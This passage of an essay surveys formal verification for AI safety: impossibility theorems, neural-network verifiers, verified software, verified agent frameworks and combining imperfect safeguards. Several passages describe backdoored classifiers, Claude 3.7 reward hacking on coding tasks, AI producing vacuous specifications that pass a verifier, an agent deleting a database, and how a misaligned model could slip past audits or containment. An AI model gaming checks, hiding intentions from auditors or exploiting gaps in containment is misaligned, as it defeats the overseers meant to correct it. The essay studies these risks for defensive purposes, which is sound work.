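In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. They count it as an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

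In the simplest version of the proof, the AI system always gives the same response to the same question, and its task is to say whether programs stop. Someone writes a program that asks the system whether that same program stops. If the system answers "stops", the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops immediately. A safe system can't answer "stops", because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove it, but the system can never give that answer.

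The same kind of question can trap people. Suppose someone asks Ann, "Will you refrain from answering yes to this question?" If she says yes, she is wrong. If she stays silent, the correct answer was yes, which everyone except Ann can say. This doesn't make Ann dangerous or unintelligent. Similarly, a system that declines to answer one contrived question fails Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of AGI but has done no harm.

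Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of safety is also far from what engineers mean by safety. Under their definition, a system that truthfully explains how to make a nerve agent is safe, and an excellent medical system that makes one harmless mistake is unsafe. They acknowledge that real deployments may use more practical definitions. They also prove a similar limit for systems that only have to give accurate probabilities, so allowing for some uncertainty does not remove the problem. But proof-based safety does not need a system that answers every question, because a gatekeeper can block an action when it has no proof that the action is safe.

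In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves a limit on safety verification using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one string, *x*, and proves that, for any large enough *n*, a sound proof system cannot prove the statement "*x* complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than *n*" for any *x*.

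The proof is by contradiction. If such proofs existed, a program could search for the first one and print the *x* it is about. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes very little space to write down (20 bits are enough for a million). So a short program would print a string that was proved to have no short program.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity, but this doesn't follow. A verifier that can't prove the behaviour is that complex may still be able to prove that it complies. Suppose the policy is that a car's chosen speed must not exceed 30 miles an hour, the input is a million random-looking camera pixels, and the output is 20. A verifier can certify compliance by comparing 20 with 30, however complex the picture is. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each output,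 would not work if complexity made compliance unprovable.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the third result, which is about systems that rewrite themselves. It treats self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next. Even when the current program is certified safe, no algorithm can tell in general whether the next one will be safe. The paper shows this by applying Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe under the rule.

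This is a fair reply to Melo and colleagues, whose exhaustive check covers only one fixed machine. It also matters in practice, because developers retrain their models often and a proof about last month's weights does not cover this month's. But Gumbau Mezquita's further claim, that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe, has simple counterexamples. If a program's first version prints 1, its second prints 2, and so on, its behaviour changes with every version, yet it is easy to prove that no version ever sends a delete command. More usefully, a system could be allowed to adopt only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but many engineers would gladly make it.

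He also argues that handing the job to another AI doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit an AGI would itself be an AGI that needs auditing. This is a real problem when the supervisor has to judge behaviour, but not when it only checks proofs, which a few hundred lines of code can do.

None of these theorems rules out a proof that a particular trained network is safe. The more serious obstacles are the amount of computation a proof would require and the difficulty of writing down what to prove.

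### How to bound a network's output

Most neural network verifiers compute bounds on a network's outputs for all inputs in a given range. The simplest method tracks an interval through the network, one operation at a time. A common operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), where *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves the difference unchanged and the output lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the specification requires the output to stay above 0.2, these two subtractions are enough to prove that the network meets it for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

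The interval method is always sound, but its bounds can be very loose. For example, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) is always 0. But when *x* is between 0 and 1, the method puts the difference between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. In a large network with many layers, such errors can build up until the bounds are useless, as with the water tank whose model allowed so much inflow that the AI could never act.

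Better verifiers track how each quantity depends on the input. When *x* lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) equals *x*, so the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0. If *x* can also be negative, say between −1 and 1, ReLU has a kink at zero and no single straight line describes it. The verifier can instead bound it between two lines, ½*x* below and ½*x* + ½ above. This puts the difference between −½ and ½, half the width that intervals give. The verifier can tighten the bound further by treating negative and positive *x* separately, since ReLU is a straight line in each case and the difference is exactly 0.

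The best current tools are based on this combination of straight-line bounds and splitting into cases. The splitting can make them slow, because every ReLU that might be on either side of its kink can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such ReLUs may have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, the same number as for the device with 300 bits of memory, and far too many to check.

Some of this difficulty is probably unavoidable. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or *c*". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails.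 A network that adds up such terms can output 0 on some combination of zeros and ones only if the whole list can be satisfied. Proving that it never outputs 0 on such inputs is as hard as proving that the list has no solution. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the worst case, and the networks people want to verify may be easier.

### What verifiers managed in 2026

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. The report on the latest contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), covers 13 tools and 30 groups of tasks. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), covers eight teams and 25 groups of tasks.

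The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the 2026 contest. It proved the required property in 1,982 of these tasks and found an input that violates the property in the other 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the tasks.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Tasks | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone stays stable | 80 | 68 | 12 |
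| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets set rules | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| MetaRoom, which recognises indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The answer survives a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The answer survives small changes to the pixels | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The car in the image is at the requested distance | 21 | 8 | 12 |

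Verifiers have improved. When researchers first studied the ACAS Xu tasks, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per task. The overall runner-up in the contest, vibecheck, was also encouraging for those who expect AI to reduce the work of verification. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344.

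The properties are often modest. In MetaRoom, the permitted camera movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The largest network in the contest, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The two image-recognising transformers in one group of tasks have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation to make verification easier.

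Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network classified 83.5 per cent of the original images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent would stay correct under any change of up to 2 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95 per cent of these photographs right, but without any such proof.

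Larger networks don't necessarily help. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate on the original images, but its proven accuracy fell to 60 per cent. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14 per cent of the images, compared with 7 per cent for the narrower network.

Verifiers can be wrong. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, usually because the tool provided no valid counterexample. One new tool had 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the winner had one. A "verified" result in this contest usually means that a large, complicated program has reported success, which is much weaker than a proof that a small checker has confirmed. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the contest.

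Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, and the result can depend on the hardware and the order of the calculations. The network as modelled and the network as run may therefore give different answers when an input is very close to the boundary between them. Some tools account for rounding, at least on certain hardware.

### Ways around the size problem

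One way to deal with large networks is to ignore what happens inside them. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, is a method of this kind. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Two nearly identical images produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so a small change to the image can't overturn a large majority.

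If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer has probability at least *p*, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every change smaller than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*), measured as the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the distance is about 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

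Because the method only needs the network's outputs, it can handle much larger networks than a tool that follows every operation. However, the guarantee applies to the noisy vote, not to the original network. It is also statistical, because the system has to estimate a lower limit for *p* from a sample.

Another approach is to understand the network well enough to write a short proof. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They used what they had learned about the model's internal workings to write what they called compact proofs, which establish a minimum accuracy with much less computation than proving it by running the model on every possible input. The better they understood the model, the tighter the bound they could prove. But each part of the model contained small irregularities that their explanation didn't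 cover, and the allowances for these added up.

Later work extended the method to small networks that do other mathematical tasks, such as combining elements of a finite group. The explanations again gave strong guarantees for only some of the networks. These experiments are useful as a strict test of whether researchers understand a model. They also suggest that proofs about large models will need either much better explanations or models with fewer irregularities.

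The most capable AI systems are far larger than these networks. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two image-recognising transformers. Nobody can currently use these methods to give strong assurances about how a frontier model will behave. In the near term, formal verification is more promising for the code that AI systems write and for the software that contains them.

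### What the proofs cover

Most of the proofs in the 2026 contest concern small changes to a particular input. Others concern controllers with two to six inputs, for which verifiers can check safety conditions across the whole range of states in which the machine is meant to operate. This is possible because engineers can write the conditions as inequalities between numbers. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a language model is honest or what it intends.

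The contest tasks closest to this subject are a group called safeNLP. One of its two networks is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the network, with about 4,000 parameters, then classifies. For each original question, the designers generated reworded versions and found the smallest box that contains all of their number lists. The verifier tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

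A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording the designers didn't think of may also fall outside the box. The proof applies only to recognising the question, so a chatbot could recognise it every time and still claim to be human.

Proofs about small changes are also a poor defence against hidden behaviour. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in an image classifier, so that a yellow square in the corner makes it label any vehicle an ambulance. A verifier might prove that the classifier's answers on 10,000 ordinary photographs stay the same under every slight change in brightness. The backdoor would still work even if all 10,000 proofs were correct, because none of those changes adds a yellow square.

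## What verified software has achieved

Ordinary software is much easier to verify than a neural network, because people write it in steps they can follow, for a purpose they can state. Computer scientists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether proofs make software more reliable, and there are now enough verified systems to check both sides' predictions against what happened. The gatekeepers and permission systems that would surround an AI agent are ordinary software, so the results apply to them fairly directly.

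### The dispute of 1979

In the 1970s some computer scientists expected programmers to start proving their programs correct. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that the effort was "bound to fail". They thought its supporters misunderstood why proofs work in mathematics. Mathematicians rarely write out every logical step, and a published proof can be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. On their account, a theorem becomes trustworthy because colleagues discuss its proof, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate, generalise and use the theorem.

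They argued that proofs about programs could never go through this process because nobody would want to read them. They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof, which he can only take on faith. Real programs also change all the time. Since altering one line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to expect the old proof to help with the new version.

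De Millo and colleagues also had doubts about specifications. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and somebody has to translate such informal requirements into formal ones without a proof that the translation is right. Even a correct proof could do harm by making designers overconfident. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors, because verified programs weren't supposed to have any. De Millo and colleagues called this danger the "Titanic effect", meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system can't fail, the worse the failure is when it comes. They wanted programmers to imitate engineers, who never expect a reliable system to be perfect.

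The journal later printed a set of mostly delighted letters, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Pomerantz, Glazer and others, 1979). Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, distinguished bugs, where a program departs from its specification, from mistakes in the specification. He thought adequate testing could find every serious bug, but that specification mistakes came to light only when users complained, and that fixing them often meant rewriting much of the system. He cited a survey in which 69 organisations spent 48 per cent of their staff time on maintaining and enhancing programs. Of that time, 17 per cent went on emergency fixes and routine debugging and 40 per cent on enhancements for users. Enhancements are only a rough measure of specification mistakes, because users also ask for things that nobody could have specified earlier.

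Two other letter writers raised problems that still apply. Joshua Turner pointed out that a machine-readable specification is a kind of program, about as long as the original program and just as likely to contain mistakes. Harvey Abramson asked who would verify the verifier.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport disagreed with the paper in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), comparing programmers who only test their work to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on a few diagrams. He wrote that "a general election" cannot settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms. He later complained that De Millo and colleagues had offered a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect far too much of it, though he admitted there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

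Omohundro has since accused the paper of setting computer science back by decades, and blames the attitude behind it for today's insecure software. This probably overstates the paper's influence. De Millo and colleagues asked readers not to make verification the only line of research, but didn't ask them to abandon it, and the research continued. The first large proofs came decades later and were still very expensive, despite much faster computers. Most companies in 1979 would have had good reason to wait even without the paper.

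### How software became reliable anyway

Tony Hoare, who invented one of the standard methods of proving programs correct, acknowledged in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) that the warnings behind such work had been too pessimistic. Professional programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, so it had seemed reasonable to expect that very large systems would be unusable. Yet telephone exchanges were running continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year, even though almost nobody had proved anything about that code.

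Hoare's explanation was that programmers had adopted the methods of other engineers. Before a project moved to its next stage, designers had to defend their work to experienced colleagues. Good teams planned severe tests before writing the code, and when a program failed one, they corrected the way they worked as well as the program. Programmers also built in a lot of redundancy. Some systems ran "software audits", programs that looked for implausible entries in their tables and reset them to safe values. In some cases this raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare noted that telephone users don't notice an occasional loss of data, but that nobody could recommend the method for air traffic control.

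He found the success of debugging harder to explain, since removing errors one at a time is like fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite. He guessed that there are two kinds of bug. Some cause trouble almost at once, and programmers soon remove them. Others cause trouble so rarely that users can live with them. Suppose engineers find 100 errors a year in a mature system, and each would be expected to cause trouble only once in 5,000 years. The system then contains roughly 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. Correcting 100 a year would remove only a fifth of them in a thousand years, so it is often sensible to leave them alone.

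This reasoning depends on who is using the program. Ordinary customers use software in much the same ways every day, so they rarely encounter the rare errors. The capable adversary whom Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind would look for them deliberately. Hoare's figures therefore explain why software could be dependable in ordinary use and still be very insecure.

Hoare did give theory some of the credit. Research on proofs had encouraged programmers to avoid tangled jumps from one part of a program to another and to use languages with strict data types. When a compiler checks that a program never puts text where a number belongs, it establishes a small property for every run of the program. Most programmers now rely on such checks without thinking of them as formal verification. *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, also credits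 the human operators who keep software systems running, whom Hoare left out.

### Counting the deaths

Hoare supported his case with a count of computer-related deaths by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Hoare describes it as covering several thousand deaths, of which software errors explain "only ten or so". But the version MacKenzie published in *Knowing Machines* lists 1,075 deaths from accidents worldwide up to the end of 1992, plus "tens" of cancer patients whose exact number is unknown. The entries in his table add up to the following totals.

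| Main cause | Deaths | Largest incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus the "tens" | An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner (290); Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course (269) |
| Physical failure or interference | 48 | Crashes of American military helicopters (22); the sinking of HMS Sheffield (20) |
| Software error | 30 | A failure to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile (28); radiation overdoses (2) |
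| Too little information | 9 | Eight separate incidents |

Software errors account for less than 3 per cent of the total. People can also die when a program does what its designers intended. Staff at a hospital in North Staffordshire applied a correction to cancer patients' radiation doses that the software had already applied, so for nine years patients received too little radiation. A proof that the program calculated doses correctly would not have helped them, but a specification that covered how staff used the program might have.

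MacKenzie gives the total as 1,100 plus or minus 1,000, because stricter definitions would lower it and including unreported industrial accidents would raise it. He also suspects that software errors are underreported, since they leave no broken part for investigators to find. *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, argued that the whole subject was too ambiguous for a count and disputed his blaming a computer for the 28 deaths from the Scud. Without those deaths, only two software deaths would remain.

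MacKenzie's figures are good evidence that careful engineering without proof kept deaths from software errors low up to 1992. They are weak evidence about security, because few of these systems were on a network that a remote attacker could reach, and most break-ins cause no deaths. They also come from systems whose designers usually knew that lives were at stake.

### Three successes

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, although De Millo and colleagues had denied that anyone could verify a system large and flexible enough to do any real-world task. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so a bug in it can undo every other protection on the computer.

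The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that this code met its specification was some 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second, similar kernel would need about six. When they compared the C code with a detailed design, they found 160 bugs. Testing and other conventional checks had caught only 16 of them. This is strong evidence against Hill's view that adequate testing finds every serious bug, although many of the 160 may have been harmless.

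Nobody has to read those 200,000 lines, because a proof-checking program called Isabelle confirms each step, and its trusted core is small enough for experts to examine. De Millo and colleagues were right that people would never read such proofs, but wrong that this would make them worthless. A small checker that thousands of people use on different proofs also gets much of the social scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues valued, which partly answers Abramson's question about who verifies the verifier.

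CompCert, a verified compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, has been compared unusually directly with unverified software. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can turn a correct program into an incorrect one without warning. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues reported three years of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs. If a program gives different answers when compiled by two different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. The tests found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested had some.

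The bugs in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. After Leroy's team fixed them, Csmith ran for the equivalent of six years on one processor without finding any case in which CompCert produced wrong code. CompCert was the only compiler in the study with this result. One of the earlier bugs came from a model gap. CompCert sometimes generated an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits that the processor reserves for it. CompCert's mathematical description of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof remained valid even when the compiler produced wrong code.

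The third success came from HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA began in 2012 to protect vehicles from hacking. One of these vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its engineers moved important functions onto seL4 and rewrote some of the most exposed components using formal methods. They left other software unverified, including the camera system, but seL4 kept it separate from everything else.

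DARPA gave a team of professional hackers full control of an aircraft's camera system and six weeks to try to compromise the rest of the aircraft. They could crash the camera software but couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight controls. At the start of the programme, hackers had been able to take over the aircraft fairly easily.

Most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness, and the trial worked because the important property didn't depend on that unproven software. The same idea applies when an untrusted AI controls a water tank through a verified gatekeeper in front of the valve. The evidence is modest because, although the proofs cover every attack their assumptions allow, people's confidence in those assumptions comes partly from six weeks of testing by one team.

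### Where verified systems have failed

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems from leading research groups. Distributed systems are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. Fonseca's team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

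| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, the disk and other software | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such mistakes are common even in mature systems without proofs. The proofs had therefore worked where they applied. The remaining bugs were concentrated where verified code met unverified code or relied on assumptions about its surroundings. In one system, if the network delivered a message twice, the computers' records could become inconsistent, because the proof assumed that each message would arrive at most once.

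The results partly support each side of the 1979 dispute. Turner had predicted the specification errors and Abramson the faults in the tools. But verification had left less code to suspect. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a testing tool that focused on the edges of the verified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Testing an unverified system is much harder because the tester has to search all of it.

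Verification also created some danger of the Titanic effect, since a developer who believed that "verified" covered the whole system would have had little reason to test the parts that failed. This danger is a reason to state exactly where a proof ends, but it doesn't show that the systems would have been safer without proofs.

### What AI does to the cost of proof

Twenty person-years of work may be worthwhile for a kernel that many machines will use for decades, but not for most software, especially if people update it every week. AI could change this, since a language model can attempt a proof thousands of times and a checker will reject every wrong attempt.

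Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean having AI write code together with a proof that the code meets a human-written specification. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he reported results from a 2025 benchmark by his group and others, and progress on an easier task in which the code already exists.

| Task | Language | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the proof for existing code | Dafny | 68 per cent in 2024, 96 per cent in 2025 |
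| Write the code and the proof | Dafny | 82 per cent |
| Write the code and the proof | Rust, with a verification tool | 44 per cent |
| Write the code and the proof | Lean | 27 per cent |

The figure of 96 per cent is the AI's success rate at supplying the hints a verifier needs, given a finished program and its specification. A typical hint is a loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time the program goes round a loop. For a program that adds up a list, the invariant might be that after *k* steps the running total equals the sum of the first *k* numbers. The verifier can check this easily but may not find it automatically. The summary on the talk's web page wrongly gives 96 per cent as the success rate for turning a neural network's knowledge into verified code, which nobody has measured.

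Success rates differ between languages for a similar reason. Dafny uses an automatic solver for most of the reasoning, so the AI has to supply only the difficult parts. In Lean, the AI usually has to spell out much more of the proof. The benchmark also uses different problems for each language, so the rates don't show exactly how much harder Lean is. Most of the problems are short, self-contained functions, so an 82 per cent success rate doesn't mean that AI could verify 82 per cent of an operating system, where thousands of functions have to work together.

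Even so, proofs that take little effort to produce would remove one of the best arguments from 1979. If a change to a program invalidates its proof, an AI system can look for a new one overnight, and nobody has to read the result. Tegmark's group is already trying this on a large program that people use, the messaging app Signal.

### Checking the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in specifications account for more of the remaining risk. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list of numbers but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. An AI system could write a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof would be valid and very short. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

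A person who writes the program would rarely make this mistake, because she knows what sorting is for. An AI system that has learned to satisfy the verifier may return an empty list because that is the easiest solution. Asking the AI to write the specification as well can make things worse, because if it works from the finished code, it may describe whatever the code does, including any bugs.

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the task of turning what a user wants into a precise specification "intent formalization". One of his proposals is to test specifications with examples, much as programmers test code. For sorting, a user might confirm that the input 3, 1, 2 should give 1, 2, 3. A tool then alters the correct output to get wrong ones, such as 1, 2 or 1, 1, 3, and checks whether the specification rejects them. The specification that requires only increasing order fails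 this test, since it accepts 1, 2. (If it counts equal neighbours as ordered, it accepts 1, 1, 3 as well.)

This method catches many careless omissions, but it depends on which examples people choose. If nobody tries a list with repeated numbers, a specification that lets the program drop duplicates may pass. People relying on a proof that covers every case would then be relying on a specification they had tested on only a few. Hill wrote in 1979 that programmers needed ways to avoid wrong specifications much more urgently than ways to prove that programs meet them, and this is even more true today.

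### Verifying the software around an agent

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies these methods to the software between an AI agent and the outside world. An agent's model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the agentic framework, turns that text into actions such as opening a file or calling another service. Moon and Varshney verify the framework but prove nothing about the model. They believe theirs is the first such proof for an agentic framework.

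They chose PocketFlow, a very small framework whose core is about 100 lines of Python. In their version, the AI can request four kinds of action, and the framework must enforce three rules: the AI may read only files inside a designated folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

The proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted types at any time, which verification researchers call "havoc" semantics. If the designated folder is *project* and the AI requests a file in the *passwords* folder, the framework must turn the request into an event with no effect. To prove that it always does so, the verifier checks that the rules hold at the start and that no action can break them in a single step from any state the framework can reach. As with the water tank, checking single steps covers every sequence of actions.

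Moon and Varshney prove this for a simple abstract model and then show that a more detailed model behaves the same way. Each step of the detailed model must match a permitted step of the abstract one, with the same action and a corresponding effect. The verification tool Dafny checks both proofs and translates the verified program into Python.

The guarantee covers only what passes through the framework. Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that the agent has no other way of affecting the outside world. If it can exploit a bug in Python or the operating system, or use a network connection that the framework doesn't control, the theorem doesn't apply. People also have to trust Dafny, its translation into Python, and the small piece of code that turns the model's text into a permitted action. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs at these same boundaries of the verified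 code. Because of these gaps, Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a conventional sandbox.

The rules may also be too weak. The PocketFlow policy checks whether a tool is on the approved list, so an approved tool that can send email may still send a harmful message. More detailed rules could limit the recipients or the size of attachments, but no rule of this type can require the message to be truthful. Moon and Varshney exclude honesty and manipulation from their method, much as Ammann excludes chatbots from hers.

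AI did most of the proof work in Moon and Varshney's system, in which two Claude models read the framework's code, wrote the specification and the models, and repaired proofs that failed. To keep the AI from merely describing the existing code, Moon and Varshney had it write the safety property without seeing how the framework worked. Each specification then had to pass three checks: Dafny had to be able to read it, and the proof had to fail both when its main content was removed and when a plausible error was added. In four runs on two small agents, every specification passed and Dafny accepted every final proof, usually within a few seconds.

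One of those successes was meaningless. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the AI see the code while it wrote the safety property. The second agent, which looks up documents before answering questions, performed sensitive actions that their standard template had no place for, and the AI left the corresponding list in the template blank. A rule that every item on a list must be permitted is always true if the list is empty, so Dafny verified it and all three checks passed, even though nothing constrained the sensitive actions. This is the empty-list problem from the sorting example, and it occurred in a system that Moon and Varshney had designed to prevent meaningless specifications. They report the problem and propose a further check that each list can contain something.

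The result is still useful, because it gives a real agentic framework a guarantee that assumes nothing about the AI. The proof's value depends mostly on how few actions the framework allows. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranks permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. This order makes sense, since somebody has to decide what an agent may do before anyone can prove that it does nothing else.

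PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the database if it had been able to act only through a verified interface with no command for deleting volumes. But programmers use coding agents largely because the agents can run almost any command. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if the interface includes a general command line, the guarantee covers only what can be proved about that command line, which is very little.

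## The mathematics of combining imperfect safeguards

An agent with a general command line can do far more than any proof about its framework covers, so its operator has to rely partly on safeguards that sometimes fail. The combined protection from several safeguards depends on how often each one fails and, even more, on how often they fail at the same time.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

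Early computer designers had to work with parts that often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to get dependable results from them. In his scheme, three machines do the same calculation, and a voting component passes on the majority's answer.

Suppose each machine is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines err, which has probability 3*η*²(1 − *η*), or if all three do, which has probability *η*³. Together these make

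3*η*² − 2*η*³.

If three machines each have an error rate of 10 per cent and err independently, their majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time: 2.7 per cent from exactly two machines erring and 0.1 per cent from all three. A second round of voting, with nine machines in three groups, lowers the error rate to about 0.2 per cent.

The voting part can also fail. If it gives the wrong result 1 per cent of the time, three machines that each have a 10 per cent error rate produce a wrong answer 3.7 per cent of the time. More rounds of voting reduce the error rate, but never below 1 per cent, because the last voting part can still fail. Von Neumann showed that if the voting parts fail more than one time in six, repeated voting leaves the answer no better than a coin toss.

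The formula also requires the machines to err independently. If all three always err together, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so voting is no better than using one machine. Voting can even be worse than using one machine. Suppose errors always come in pairs, with machines A and B wrong together 5 per cent of the time, A and C another 5 per cent, and B and C another 5 per cent. Each machine is still wrong only 10 per cent of the time, but the majority is wrong 15 per cent of the time.

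In von Neumann's more advanced design, each message travels along a bundle of many lines. Lines that branch from the same source carry the same error, so he shuffled the lines before each new vote to make the errors within that vote more independent. Nobody has an equivalent of this shuffle for the safeguards around an AI system.

### The bumpers plan

Bowman's plan for Anthropic takes its name from the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It has seven steps.

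1. Train a base model.
2. Fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest with the methods developers already use.
3. Audit it at several points with many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings and prompting it outside its usual role as an assistant.
4. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, quickly work out the approximate cause.
5. Go back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and try again, using what the audit revealed.
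6. Repeat until the signs disappear. If attempts keep failing in the same way, change the plan and explain why alignment looks so hard.
7. Release the model but keep monitoring it, and return to step 4 if serious warning signs appear.

Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. Tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was finding ways to get credit for coding tasks without properly doing them. The company adjusted the fine-tuning, which partly solved the problem.

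Bowman expects the process to end after a fairly small number of rounds with a model that is very likely to be aligned, though he says he isn't certain. He wouldn't rely on any single method, but he thinks about six "largely-independent" ones, each done to a high standard, should detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving any hint in its written reasoning or internal representations, and also tell real opportunities to cause harm from many artificial ones.

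If a single alarm is enough to stop a model, a misaligned model gets through only when every check misses it. If six independent checks each miss 10 per cent of misaligned models, all six will miss about one in a million (0.1⁶).

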